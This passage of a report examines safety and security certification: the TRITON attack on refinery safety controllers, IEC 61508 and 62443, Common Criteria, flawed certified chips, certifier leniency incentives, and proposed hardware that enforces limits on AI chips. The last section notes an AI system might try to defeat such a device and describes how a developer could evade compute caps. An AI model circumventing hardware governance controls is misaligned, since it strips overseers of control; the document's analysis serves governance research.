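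Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) reconstructs the timeline from public reports. By May 2017 the intruders had entered the company's office network through a badly configured firewall, and they then reached the networks that run the plant. In early June, the malware accidentally shut down one safety controller and stopped the refinery for a week. According to a 2019 E&E News investigation, Schneider Electric's specialists took the controller back to their laboratory but found nothing very unusual. The plant restarted with the intruders still in its networks.

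On the evening of 4 August, six controllers started a safety shutdown while the control room's screens looked normal. The plant was shut down for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue, but there was no physical damage. This time the investigators looked more widely and found the malware.

The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware, which caused an anomaly the controllers detected. Idaho National Laboratory adds that the redundant processors' copies of the program had failed a validation check. A protection designed for random faults therefore stopped the attack, but only because the attackers had made a mistake. In Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* (2018), Andrew Kling, Schneider Electric's director of cybersecurity, says the malware would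 probably have gone unnoticed if the plant had not tripped.

Reliability engineers class a needless trip as a safe failure, and a maintenance team has little reason to suspect sabotage when a controller fails in the safe direction. Treating the June shutdown this way gave the intruders two more months. Idaho National Laboratory lists 41 signs of the intrusion that preceded the August shutdown, and judges that staff had a better than usual chance of noticing 14 of them.

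In March 2022, the US government unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that he and others designed the malware to make the safety systems operate unsafely while appearing normal. They also allegedly tried and failed to break into the computers of an American company with similar refineries. Attackers, unlike random faults, can learn from an investigation. According to the FBI, the intruders returned to the Saudi plant's files after August to study how it had responded.

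### What the certificate, the plant and the product contributed

TÜV Rheinland's 2006 certificate for TRICON version 10.2.1 did not cover deliberate attack, and the refinery ran a later version, 10.3. The attack shows how much the certification left unexamined, but it doesn't prove that the certificate was wrong. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018) describes two flaws in the main processor's firmware, versions 10.0 to 10.4, a range that includes the version certified in 2006. In both cases the firmware used data that it should have checked first.

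Schneider Electric and the US government found these flaws only while investigating the malware, about eleven years after certification. A safety assessor might have questioned the missing checks, since data can also be corrupted by accident. But an assessor thinking about accidents has little reason to ask how a skilled intruder could exploit the omission.

Schneider Electric first said that the malware used no inherent vulnerability in its devices. It soon acknowledged a previously unknown flaw in some older versions, as SecurityWeek reported, but maintained that the attack would have failed if the plant had followed good practice. ICS-CERT's findings support this. The malware needed access to the safety network, and a physical key switch on the controller had to be in the "PROGRAM" position. Schneider Electric instructed users to isolate the network and never leave the key in that position.

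Two of the guides that contain such security instructions are also listed as user documents in TÜV Rheinland's test report, which is in the NRC's files. The refinery may therefore have broken the conditions of its safety certificate as well as ignored the manufacturer's advice. But the customer's mistake of leaving the key in does not fully excuse the product. Engineers need to change programs, and sooner or later one of them will forget the key, so it is also a weakness in the product if this can lead to complete loss of control.

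Schneider Electric fixed the flaws in version 11.3, released in June 2018, ten months after the shutdown. According to the FBI, plants were still running vulnerable versions in March 2022.

Other weaknesses stayed out of public view for longer. Schneider Electric's *Legacy Triconex Product Vulnerabilities (V2.1)* (2020) lists five flaws that the Triconex business corrected between 2009 and 2015 and disclosed directly to customers at the time. The flaws entered the public catalogue of vulnerabilities only in 2020, after an independent researcher reported them again. Until then, an owner who missed the original notice could have searched public databases without finding them. One of the flaws was a leftover account in a communication module, which could allow improper access in versions 10.2.0 to 10.5.3.

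### What IEC 61508 requires

The current edition of IEC 61508 has very little on security. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* collects the relevant clauses. If the hazard analysis finds that malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, the developer "should" analyse the threats and then the vulnerabilities. In IEC standards, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. Part 2, on hardware, has no clause on security. Part 3 requires the safety manual to describe any security measures the developer has taken, but does not require any.

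IEC 61511 has stricter requirements, but they apply mainly to the plant. Its 2016 edition requires a security risk assessment of the safety system, a design that can withstand the risks identified, and controls on who may change the program. The chapter concludes that neither standard would prevent well-known problems such as default passwords and undocumented internet connections.

There is a reasonable case for keeping safety and security separate, because attack techniques change much faster than IEC 61508, whose 2010 edition is still in force. But each specialist may then assume that somebody else has dealt with security. For example, the OPC Foundation, which publishes industrial communication standards, leaves security out of the compliance tests for one of its functional safety specifications because it assumes that the underlying mechanisms are already secure. It tells users to carry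 out a separate threat analysis under IEC 62443. The IEC has also published guidance on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together, which BSI, the British standards body, describes in *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*.

### Certificates under IEC 62443

Certifiers responded by offering a second certificate, based on IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Separate parts of the series cover the manufacturer's development process, components such as controllers, and complete systems. The best-known certification scheme is ISASecure, run by an institute that represents plant owners, manufacturers and certifiers. TÜV Rheinland issues ISASecure and functional safety certificates, so a manufacturer can buy both from the same company.

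The certifier both evaluates the product and issues the certificate. ISASecure's rules require it to be accredited as a certification body and as a test laboratory. According to *IEC 62443-4-2, the need to secure components*, an article from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the assessor's main steps are to examine the development process and the records it produced for this product, check the product's security functions, and test the product for vulnerabilities.

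The standard has four security levels. This table adapts the summary in Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*.

| Security level | Assumed source of harm | Skills | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mistakes and casual misuse | None | One individual |
| 2 | Ordinary criminal or hacker | General | Low |
| 3 | Activist or terrorist | Specific to industrial systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Nation state | Specific to industrial systems | Extensive |

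TÜV Rheinland (2023) certified the Tricon CX, the successor to the controller in the Saudi attack, at Security Level 1. The programming tool's ISASecure certificate lists the same level. A buyer may therefore see SIL 3 on one certificate and Security Level 1 on another for the same family of controllers. But the US government attributes the attack on that family to a state institute, the kind of attacker assumed at Level 4.

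Like Schneider Electric, ABB, Emerson and Honeywell have products listed at Level 1 in ISASecure's register of certified systems. The ISA Security Compliance Institute, which runs the scheme, recommends at least Level 2. Its *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) points out that Level 1 protects only against coincidental or casual access and misuse.

A Level 1 controller may resist attack better than its level implies. The development process requirements apply at every level, and ICS-CERT relays the manufacturer's statement that the Tricon CX includes defences against TRITON's techniques. But a Level 1 certificate isn't evidence that those defences would stop a capable attacker.

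Results may also depend on the certifier. In 2025 the IEC published a common method for evaluating components, so that different evaluators would reach the same result. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025) does not prescribe particular tools for vulnerability or penetration testing, so a thorough laboratory could still find vulnerabilities that a hurried one misses.

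### Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3

Makers of secure chips and encryption equipment usually seek other certificates. Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, is an international framework for evaluating the security of computer products. It is the usual choice for the chips in passports, bank cards and security keys. FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys.

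In both schemes a private laboratory does the testing, and a government agency usually issues the certificate. In Germany, for example, the Federal Office for Information Security certifies secure chips under Common Criteria. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the FIPS 140-3 programme. The agency reviews the laboratory's report, so a second organisation has to be satisfied before the manufacturer gets a certificate. This is a stronger separation than in functional safety, where colleagues at the same certification body normally review the assessors' work.

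Common Criteria laboratories score each attack by the effort it would take, counting time, expertise, knowledge of the design, access and equipment. A chip at the highest level of vulnerability testing must resist every attack the laboratory can devise that scores below a very demanding threshold. This scoring suits deliberate attacks better than a failure probability does, but the result depends on the laboratory thinking of the right attack.

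FIPS 140-3 defines four levels of protective features rather than rating an attacker in this way. At Level 2, tampering must leave visible evidence, and at Level 3 the module must also respond to the tampering, for example by erasing its keys. Level 4 adds protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

The times in this table are typical, and individual products vary widely.

| | IEC 62443 through ISASecure | Common Criteria for secure chips | FIPS 140-3 |
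|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Private certifier | Private laboratory | Private laboratory |
| Who issues the certificate | The same certifier | Usually a government agency | NIST and its Canadian partner |
| Assumed attacker | From careless user to nation state, by level | Up to a skilled, well-equipped specialist | Not rated; features set by level |
| Time to approval | Usually months | Often about a year for a new chip | Months of testing, then often more than a year in a queue |

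NIST has tried to shorten the queue by issuing some interim certificates after a lighter review. These certificates are valid for two years instead of the usual five. Certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, were scheduled to move to a historical list in September 2026, which put more pressure on manufacturers to finish certification.

### Flaws in certified chips

In October 2017, researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed a flaw, known as ROCA, in software that the German company Infineon supplied with its secure chips. The chips generated weak encryption keys, so an attacker could work out a secret key from the matching public one. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Matus Nemec and colleagues, reports the flaw in products with Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 certificates. The flaw dated from 2012 or earlier. Estonia had to suspend the digital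 certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards until the cardholders updated them.

A second flaw, in another part of Infineon's cryptographic software, took even longer to emerge. Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, disclosed it in September 2024 under the name EUCLEAK. An attacker needs physical possession of an affected security key, specialist skills and laboratory equipment to extract a secret and make a working copy of the key, so most owners face little risk. But Roche calculated that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

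Those 80 evaluations can't have been 80 independent searches with a good chance of success. If each had had even a 10 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them missed it would be:

0.9⁸⁰ = 0.0002

Either the chance was much lower, or the evaluations repeated the same omission. The second explanation is plausible because evaluators of a card or passport normally rely on the existing certificate for the chip inside it.

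Larger studies have had similar results. In *sec-certs* (2024), Adam Janovsky and colleagues, also at Masaryk University, automatically analysed thousands of Common Criteria certificates and matched them with a public vulnerability database. Some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities, which is mild evidence that parts of the process work. This is only a correlation, however, and researchers examine some products much more closely than others. A companion study, *Chain of Trust*, examined references among 5,394 certificates and identified about a dozen components on which at least a tenth of the certified products rely. A mistake in evaluating one of those components could affect many products.

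Laboratories also find flaws before a product goes on sale, but the public rarely hears of them, so the known failures can't be used to estimate what share of flaws the evaluations catch. They do show that certified products can contain a serious flaw for a decade or more, even when a government agency issued the certificate after testing against skilled attackers.

### Quick patches and slow re-assessment

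Once a flaw becomes public, every unpatched copy is easier to attack, so security specialists want manufacturers to fix it within days or weeks. But a patch for a safety controller first needs the impact analysis described earlier and often the certifier's approval. The plant may then have to stop production to install the patch, and many plants wait for a planned shutdown to do this.

Both sides of this conflict are reasonable. A hurried patch with a mistake in it could disable the pressure trip in every plant that installs it, even if no attacker ever appears, but delaying the patch leaves those plants exposed to attack.

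Secure chips have the same problem. When Roche published EUCLEAK, Infineon already had a corrected version of its software, but as far as he knew, it had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. YubiKeys, a popular make of security key, have firmware that is fixed at the factory. This keeps out malicious updates, but it also meant that owners of affected keys could not install any correction.

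Certifiers and manufacturers have found several ways to reduce the delay, one of which is to put much of the protection outside the controller. TÜV Rheinland's list for the Triconex system certificate requires a certified firewall and a certified network switch. The plant can patch the firewall without changing the safety program. Jeffries and colleagues go further and recommend protection that malware can't reach, such as a mechanical relief valve, which would still open if an intruder disabled the pressure trip.

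Another is to assess small releases frequently. Between November 2023 and September 2025, TÜV Rheinland issued nine security reports on seven versions of the Tricon CX. That is about one every twelve weeks, far more often than a new certification every few years. But the list does not show how long each correction waited for its report, and the safety assessment of each version is separate.

Certifiers can also approve the manufacturer's process for making patches. The Tricon CX certificate remains valid only while the product stays under a certified development process, for which Schneider Electric obtained a new ISASecure certificate in 2026. TÜV NORD (2025) assessed a Siemens development process and found that Siemens met all five requirements for security updates. Such approval gives buyers some confidence that patches will be released and tested, but it doesn't establish that a particular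 patch leaves the safety function intact.

The EU's version of Common Criteria, in use since February 2025, deals most directly with urgent patches to certified products. A manufacturer can have its patching procedure evaluated along with the product. If it later discovers a critical vulnerability, it may release the patch while the laboratory re-evaluates the product. Functional safety certifiers could copy this rule for changes confined to, say, a communication module, but it would be a poor rule for the code that controls whether a valve closes.

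European law is making the conflict harder to avoid. From January 2027, the new machinery regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-related control systems against deliberate as well as accidental corruption. From September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most products with digital elements, requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. From December 2027, it also requires them to provide security updates without delay, but it sets no deadline for functional safety certifiers to re-assess those updates.

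## Who pays the certifier and what that does

A manufacturer that needs a certifier to approve a patch quickly is also that certifier's customer. It chooses the certifier, pays for the assessment and can take its next product elsewhere. A plant that buys a certified controller relies on the certificate but usually has no contract with the certifier. If a pressure vessel there bursts, the people most likely to be hurt are the plant's workers and neighbours, who have no say in the choice of certifier and will probably never see the certificate.

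The boiler owners who founded the first TÜV associations paid for inspections of their own boilers, so they risked their own property if an inspector was careless. A manufacturer of safety controllers, which now pays the certifier, loses much less when a customer's vessel bursts, particularly if nobody can show that the controller was at fault.

### How the money could affect an assessment

The 61508 Association accepts that certification is a commercial relationship and says it needs to balance commercial and safety interests. It recommends that certifiers build safeguards for their impartiality into their quality programmes or safety culture.

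The commercial pressure comes mainly from competition. A manufacturer can ask several certifiers for quotes, and Intertek notes that certifiers may interpret IEC 61508 differently and that their reports vary in depth. The manufacturer can therefore shop for an easier interpretation as well as a lower price. Even an honest project manager who thinks two certifiers are equally respectable will naturally prefer the one that asks for fewer tests and can finish before the product launch.

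Certifiers compete on strictness too. exida says that, unlike other agencies, it does not accept a study of warranty returns as the only evidence for a failure rate. It also says that some accredited certifiers do not follow their accredited process, and so cannot put the accreditation body's logo on the certificate. exida has a commercial interest in both claims. If both are true, manufacturers could use them to find an easier assessment, and buyers could use them to decide what to avoid.

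Assessment reports are generally confidential, so two certificates may look equally good to a buyer even if one assessor spent twice as long on the software. This makes strictness hard to sell, and a certifier that does the extra work has to charge for it or earn less.

Like exida, many certifiers also sell training, advice or software. Intertek's article on weak certificates ends by offering manufacturers support through the whole assessment, and Intertek will also review certificates that other bodies have issued. There is nothing wrong with a certifier teaching engineers what the standard requires, but a customer that buys courses and software as well as certificates is worth more than one assessment fee, and a certifier that offends it risks losing all of that business.

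Larger customers also have more influence over a certifier. exida counted more than 500 certifications by June 2016 and more than 600 a year later, or roughly 100 a year, so losing a manufacturer with a single product would hardly have hurt it. Losing one with 20 certified products, each of which needs attention whenever its firmware changes, would have hurt it much more.

### What the impartiality rules forbid

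ISO/IEC 17065 bars an accredited certifier from designing or making the products it certifies, or consulting for the manufacturer on them. It may run general training courses, but it may not suggest that certification will be easier, faster or cheaper for customers who use a particular consultant. Anyone who has advised on a product must stay out of the review and the certification decision for a set period.

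In practice, assessment is hard to separate from advice. An assessor may tell a manufacturer that its controller does not detect a certain memory fault. The manufacturer's engineers will then ask what would be acceptable, and a helpful answer can easily become a design suggestion.

These rules mainly guard against assessors judging their own work and do much less to counter the certifier's wish to keep a customer. The certifier has to identify financial pressures on its impartiality and show how it controls them, but it may still take all its income from the companies it assesses. EU law is a little stricter for notified bodies, whose managers and assessors may not receive pay that depends on the number of assessments or their results. This protects the individual assessor, but the firm still needs customers, and the rule does not apply to a voluntary IEC 61508 certificate.

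### The reputation argument

At the July 2022 meeting of the advisory committee, Charles Brown asked what incentive anyone in the chain had to find a problem. Andrew Nack, speaking for the Nuclear Energy Institute, answered that certification is "a reputation driven business", according to NRC's transcript. He said manufacturers pay for the evaluation whether or not the product passes, so the certifier does not depend on successful certifications. He added that if exida-certified products began to fail often, users would stop accepting exida's certificates and might insist on TÜV's.

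Brown objected that the certifier and its accreditation body "might be in bed together", in which case the plant would be captive without knowing it. Shortly before Nack's argument, Vicki Bier had given a similar warning about the big accounting firms. She hoped physical inspection would make this kind of checking more reliable, but still considered capture a risk.

The best-known case is Arthur Andersen, though Bier did not name a firm. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other services. Enron's accounting fraud came to light in 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year. Nack is therefore right that a loss of reputation can destroy an auditor, but Andersen's partners presumably knew that and still were not strict enough.

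The first half of Nack's argument is true only of the current fee. A manufacturer that fails an assessment still pays for it, but can take its next five products to a competing certifier. Certifiers may seldom need to refuse a certificate outright, because the manufacturer can fix the problems and return. This makes it easier to be strict, since "not yet" offends less than "no". It also suggests that a lenient assessor would accept a thin explanation and close a finding the week before the launch, and that nobody involved would think of this as selling a certificate.

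The second half depends on users noticing failures and blaming the certifier. When Nack described the one product in EPRI's data that failed more often than its certificate stated, he did not mention any user who lost confidence in the certifier. The assessors may have done nothing wrong, but users would have to work out who was at fault in every case before they could punish the right company.

Abandoning a certifier is also expensive. Three firms issue most of the certificates, and a plant that already has 50 controllers certified by one of them can't replace them all if it begins to doubt that firm.

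### When leniency pays

The reputation argument can be put as a simple condition. Let G be the business that a certifier gains or keeps by being lenient, p the probability that the leniency comes to light, and L what the certifier would then lose. Leniency pays, in purely financial terms, when

G > p × L

Suppose a manufacturer will bring €300,000 of future business if the assessor closes a doubtful finding, and the certifier would lose €20 million if the leniency became known (all the figures in this example are invented). The certifier should refuse if p is above 1.5 per cent. That looks like a low threshold, but several things have to happen before the leniency comes to light:

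| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The doubtful finding conceals a dangerous fault | 0.2 |
| The fault causes a serious failure during the product's life | 0.3 |
| Investigators trace the failure to the fault | 0.5 |
| They, or a court, hold the certifier responsible | 0.2 |
| All four | 0.006 |

The expected loss is 0.006 × €20 million = €120,000, so leniency pays. If investigators looked at the certifier's work more often and the last probability rose to 0.6, the expected loss would be €360,000 and leniency would no longer pay.

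The pressure trip shows why the middle steps are so uncertain. With the failure rates used earlier, it fails in about 0.54 per cent of demands, mostly because of the valve. Suppose a lenient assessment passes a controller ten times worse than its certificate states, with a PFDavg of 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁴. The whole trip would then fail in about 0.63 per cent of demands. With one demand a year, that means an average of one failure every 160 years instead of every 187, and no one could detect the difference at a single plant.

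Even 1,000 such plants together would have about 6.3 failures a year instead of 5.4, which is well within the normal variation from year to year. The difference would be clearer if someone investigated each failure and recorded which element caused it, because the controllers would account for one failure every year instead of the expected one every ten years. A few years of good records could expose the problem, but the field studies discussed earlier found that such records are scarce.

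Blame for an accident is also easy to share, and each party's account may be true. The manufacturer may blame the plant's program or maintenance, and the plant may blame the manufacturer. The certifier can say that it judged a sample against a standard, on the manufacturer's evidence and under the conditions in the safety manual.

Nack's argument is stronger for sensors and valves, whose failures users see more often. It is also stronger when applied to a certifier that is careless with everything than to one that occasionally makes an exception for a valuable customer. The condition describes a temptation, which many assessors will resist because they are conscientious engineers who do not want to endanger anyone. The calculation leaves out this conscientiousness, which may well be the strongest protection the present system has.

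### Indirect evidence from other inspections

No published study appears to have measured leniency in functional safety certification. Such a study would have to compare certificates with an independent measure of how well the products meet the standard, and nobody has collected that data. The available evidence is indirect because it comes from other kinds of inspection and auditing.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 American test stations. Stations with more local competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, because drivers wanted a pass and could go to another station to get one.

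The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Highly polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor, who was supposed to measure their emissions in three seasons of the year. The system already had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed qualified staff and a new licence every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

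Plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees, so the researchers concluded that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in and around two cities in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 of them in the ordinary system and changed four things for the other 233:

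- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

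The researchers also had the colleges repeat some readings at plants in the ordinary system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings put 59 per cent of the plants above it. The false readings clustered just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the audit readings in the ordinary system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false readings by about 80 per cent.

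Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The improvement persisted when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself. This is especially relevant to certifiers because the same auditors, with the same qualifications, reported more honestly when the plant was not their customer.

In response, the plants' average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for policymakers, describes a parallel trial that doubled government inspections from two a year to four. The plants inspected more often received more citations for violations, but in the preliminary analysis their pollution did not fall significantly.

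In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also tested whether a good reputation pays in a market where most customers want leniency. They estimated the accuracy of 17 auditors whom plants had hired in the ordinary way. Fifteen appeared to report too little pollution, seven by a statistically significant amount. But a few were accurate, and they seemed to earn more both as auditors and as consultants, probably because cleaner plants hired them to convince the regulator. With so few auditors, the difference in audit fees could be chance, but the pattern is plausible and supports half of Nack's argument. A reputation for accuracy had some value, but the lenient auditors stayed in business alongside the accurate ones.

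The 29 per cent figure from Gujarat does not carry over to IEC 61508. The Gujarat auditors were small local firms working below cost, while the big certifiers are accredited international companies with reputations to protect, and their customers have usually invested in a safe design before the assessor arrives. But a college could check a Gujarat auditor's reading within weeks by taking another sample. Nobody can check a judgement about software development as easily, so leniency should be harder to detect in functional safety, even if it is less common.

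### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

Two well-known disasters involved other divisions of the TÜV companies. Neither concerned IEC 61508, but they show what a certifier may lose when a customer's product fails.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received PIP implants before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. A court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013.

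PIP had hired a TÜV Rheinland company as its notified body. The company had to examine the design documents and audit the quality system, but not test implants from the production line. The Court of Justice of the European Union recorded that TÜV Rheinland announced all eight of its visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008. In that time, it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants themselves examined. TÜV Rheinland says in its defence that it did what the law required and that PIP deliberately deceived it.

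In February 2017, the Court of Justice largely accepted this reading. It ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or look at business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. It left the question of damages for patients to national law. The German courts then rejected the claim that had led to the ruling. But in 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a notified body can in principle be liable for such harm, and sent a health insurer's case back to a lower court.

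A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed this in 2015, and France's highest court overturned the appeal ruling in 2018. In May 2021, the Paris appeal court found that the company had been negligent. By then, 11 years after the fraud was discovered, many of the women were still waiting for a final decision on compensation.

A loss that uncertain and delayed does little to deter a manager who has to meet this year's sales target. The EU acted more directly by changing the inspection rules for medical devices, and notified bodies must now make an unannounced audit at least once every five years. IEC 61508 has no such requirement for certifiers, although an unannounced visit could also reveal that a controller factory had switched to a cheaper component.

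### TÜV SÜD and the Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a mining waste dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. Brazilian rules required regular declarations that the dam was stable, and Vale had hired TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary to assess it. The subsidiary's engineers signed such declarations in June and September 2018.

The main danger was liquefaction, in which wet mining waste suddenly loses its strength and flows. The engineers calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against it, meaning the dam was only 9 per cent stronger than it needed to be. Many specialists recommended at least 1.3. In a May 2018 email that investigators later obtained, one engineer wrote that the dam would probably not pass and that, strictly, they could not sign. He expected Vale to press them on whether they would sign anyway.

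Prosecutors alleged that Vale rewarded consultants who signed and dropped those who refused. If so, consultants faced the pressure that concern for reputation is supposed to outweigh. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility and maintains that the declarations were lawful and met the standards in force, and that Vale, as the operator, was responsible for the dam's safety. Professionals could reasonably disagree, because the Brazilian rules did not clearly prescribe the figure of 1.3 for this type of analysis.

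In January 2020, state prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, five of them from TÜV SÜD. The case moved to the federal courts, which accepted new charges in January 2023. Relatives of the victims and the municipality of Brumadinho also brought claims against TÜV SÜD in Munich. By January 2025, six years after the collapse, no court had convicted anyone or given a final ruling on TÜV SÜD's liability.

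The engineers at Brumadinho apparently saw the problem and had to decide whether to refuse a customer. TÜV Rheinland's auditors say PIP hid its problem from them, and better inspection methods might have exposed it. Such methods would have made little difference at Brumadinho, where the remedy would have been to stop Vale from choosing and paying the people who had to sign.

### Possible remedies

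The table compares the main proposals by their effect on the condition G > p × L.

| Remedy | Effect | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Reduces G, because strictness no longer costs the certifier its next contract | Nobody has authority to assign certifiers for a voluntary certificate |
| Pooled fees | Reduce G, because the manufacturer can't bargain or withhold payment | Someone has to set a fee that covers a thorough assessment |
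| Repeat assessments | Raise p | Cost, and access to confidential files |
| Published reports | Raise p, and let buyers reward thorough work | Trade secrets, and details that could help an attacker |
| Liability and insurance | Raise L | Fault is hard to prove and cases last for years |

Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the changes in Gujarat, but they explain why each one probably needs the others. If the fee is fixed but nobody checks the readings, a plant can secretly pay the auditor. If someone checks the readings but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still attracts customers. If the regulator assigns auditors but the fee is too low, they can't afford to do the work.

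Random assignment would be hard to introduce for functional safety. Few certifiers can assess a complex controller, and a manufacturer that disliked its assigned certifier could get a certificate outside the system. A group of large buyers might have more success. If the major oil companies agreed to prefer controllers assessed by a certifier the companies had chosen, manufacturers with good products might accept, for the same reason the cleaner plants in Gujarat hired accurate auditors.

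A milder reform is to require companies to change certifiers regularly. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported such a rule for auditors after the Enron scandal, but Congress did not adopt it. In functional safety, a new certifier would have to learn a complicated product from the beginning, but it would also be less inclined to defend an old mistake.

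Repeat assessments look the most practical, and they would go further than today's accreditation audits. Suppose a certifier issues 100 certificates a year at €100,000 each, and an independent team repeats five of the assessments at full cost. Spreading that cost over all the customers adds €5,000, or 5 per cent, to the price of each certificate. If the team would notice a wrongly closed finding half the time, repeat assessments alone create a 2.5 per cent chance of exposure, about four times the 0.6 per cent in the earlier example. Leniency would then no longer be profitable if exposure still cost the certifier about €20 million.

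Publishing reports would cost less. Manufacturers could keep their circuit diagrams and source code secret while certifiers published the number of findings, the subject of each and the evidence that closed it. A buyer could then at least see that one assessor had raised 60 findings and another only three. Buyers would need to read the numbers carefully, because a well-designed product should produce fewer findings.

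Liability works best when somebody with money at stake checks the certifier before an accident. Notified bodies in the EU must normally carry liability insurance, and an insurer could charge a careless certifier more, though it would lack the same failure data as everyone else. FM Approvals is closer to the old boiler associations, because it belongs to a property insurer that pays when its customers' plants burn or explode. That gives it a reason to be strict, at least about products that protect insured property.

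Planting flaws would be a better test of leniency. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by David Rahman in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. In functional safety, an accreditation body could work with a manufacturer to put known flaws into the documents and code of a trial product, then submit it to several certifiers under an ordinary contract. A certifier that found all of 30 representative flaws would have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that it misses fewer than one in ten of that kind. The organisers would also need the assessors' notes to tell whether an assessor saw a flaw and let it pass, which is leniency, or overlooked it through lack of skill.

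## Who could certify devices that enforce limits on AI

Anyone certifying a device that limits AI chips would have to treat the customer as a possible attacker, which assessors of safety controllers seldom do. A refinery owner wants the pressure trip to work, but the owner of an AI data centre may benefit if the limiting device fails, and an AI system running on the chips might try to defeat the device.

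Enforcement built into AI chips is still largely theoretical, according to the survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). But the proposals are specific enough to work out what a certificate would have to cover, and one small prototype has already been through thousands of tests.

### The proposed devices

The most ambitious proposal, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), is for hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a formal specification. Tegmark and Omohundro call such a device a provable contract and would put one in every sensitive machine. A graphics processor (GPU) would need a proof of safety to run any AI program, and a DNA synthesis machine would need one to make anything. An AI system could write both the program and the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A checker for the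 proof language Metamath takes only 300 lines of code. AI would not write the proof checker, and humans would remain responsible for the specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that safety requires proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This argument is convincing for a system that mathematics describes completely, but a chip is also a physical object, and a well-timed voltage pulse can make it skip a check that the proof relies on. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that tamper detection is an unsolved problem.

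Writing the specification is harder still. They suggest starting with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and they leave how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct" for later. AI has become much better at writing proofs since 2023, but a proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design closer to existing technology. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a small "guarantee processor", through which all the chip's data would pass. Depending on its rules, the processor could stop a training run that exceeded a set amount of computation, or prevent the chip from working outside an approved region. It could also block the chip after, say, three months without a firmware update, so that owners could not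 avoid new rules by skipping updates.

To limit computation across thousands of chips, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that each guarantee processor attach a log of all contributing work to the data it sends. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A single running total would count the first chip's operations twice and reach 5,000 instead of 3,000, so the log needs a separate entry for each source.

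A developer could also save a half-trained model and reload it as "new" data. Petrie and Aarne suggest holding back unexplained data for a few months. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, a run of 10²⁷ would take ten stages and at least 30 months. The delay would considerably slow a developer determined to cheat, but wouldn't prevent the cheating.

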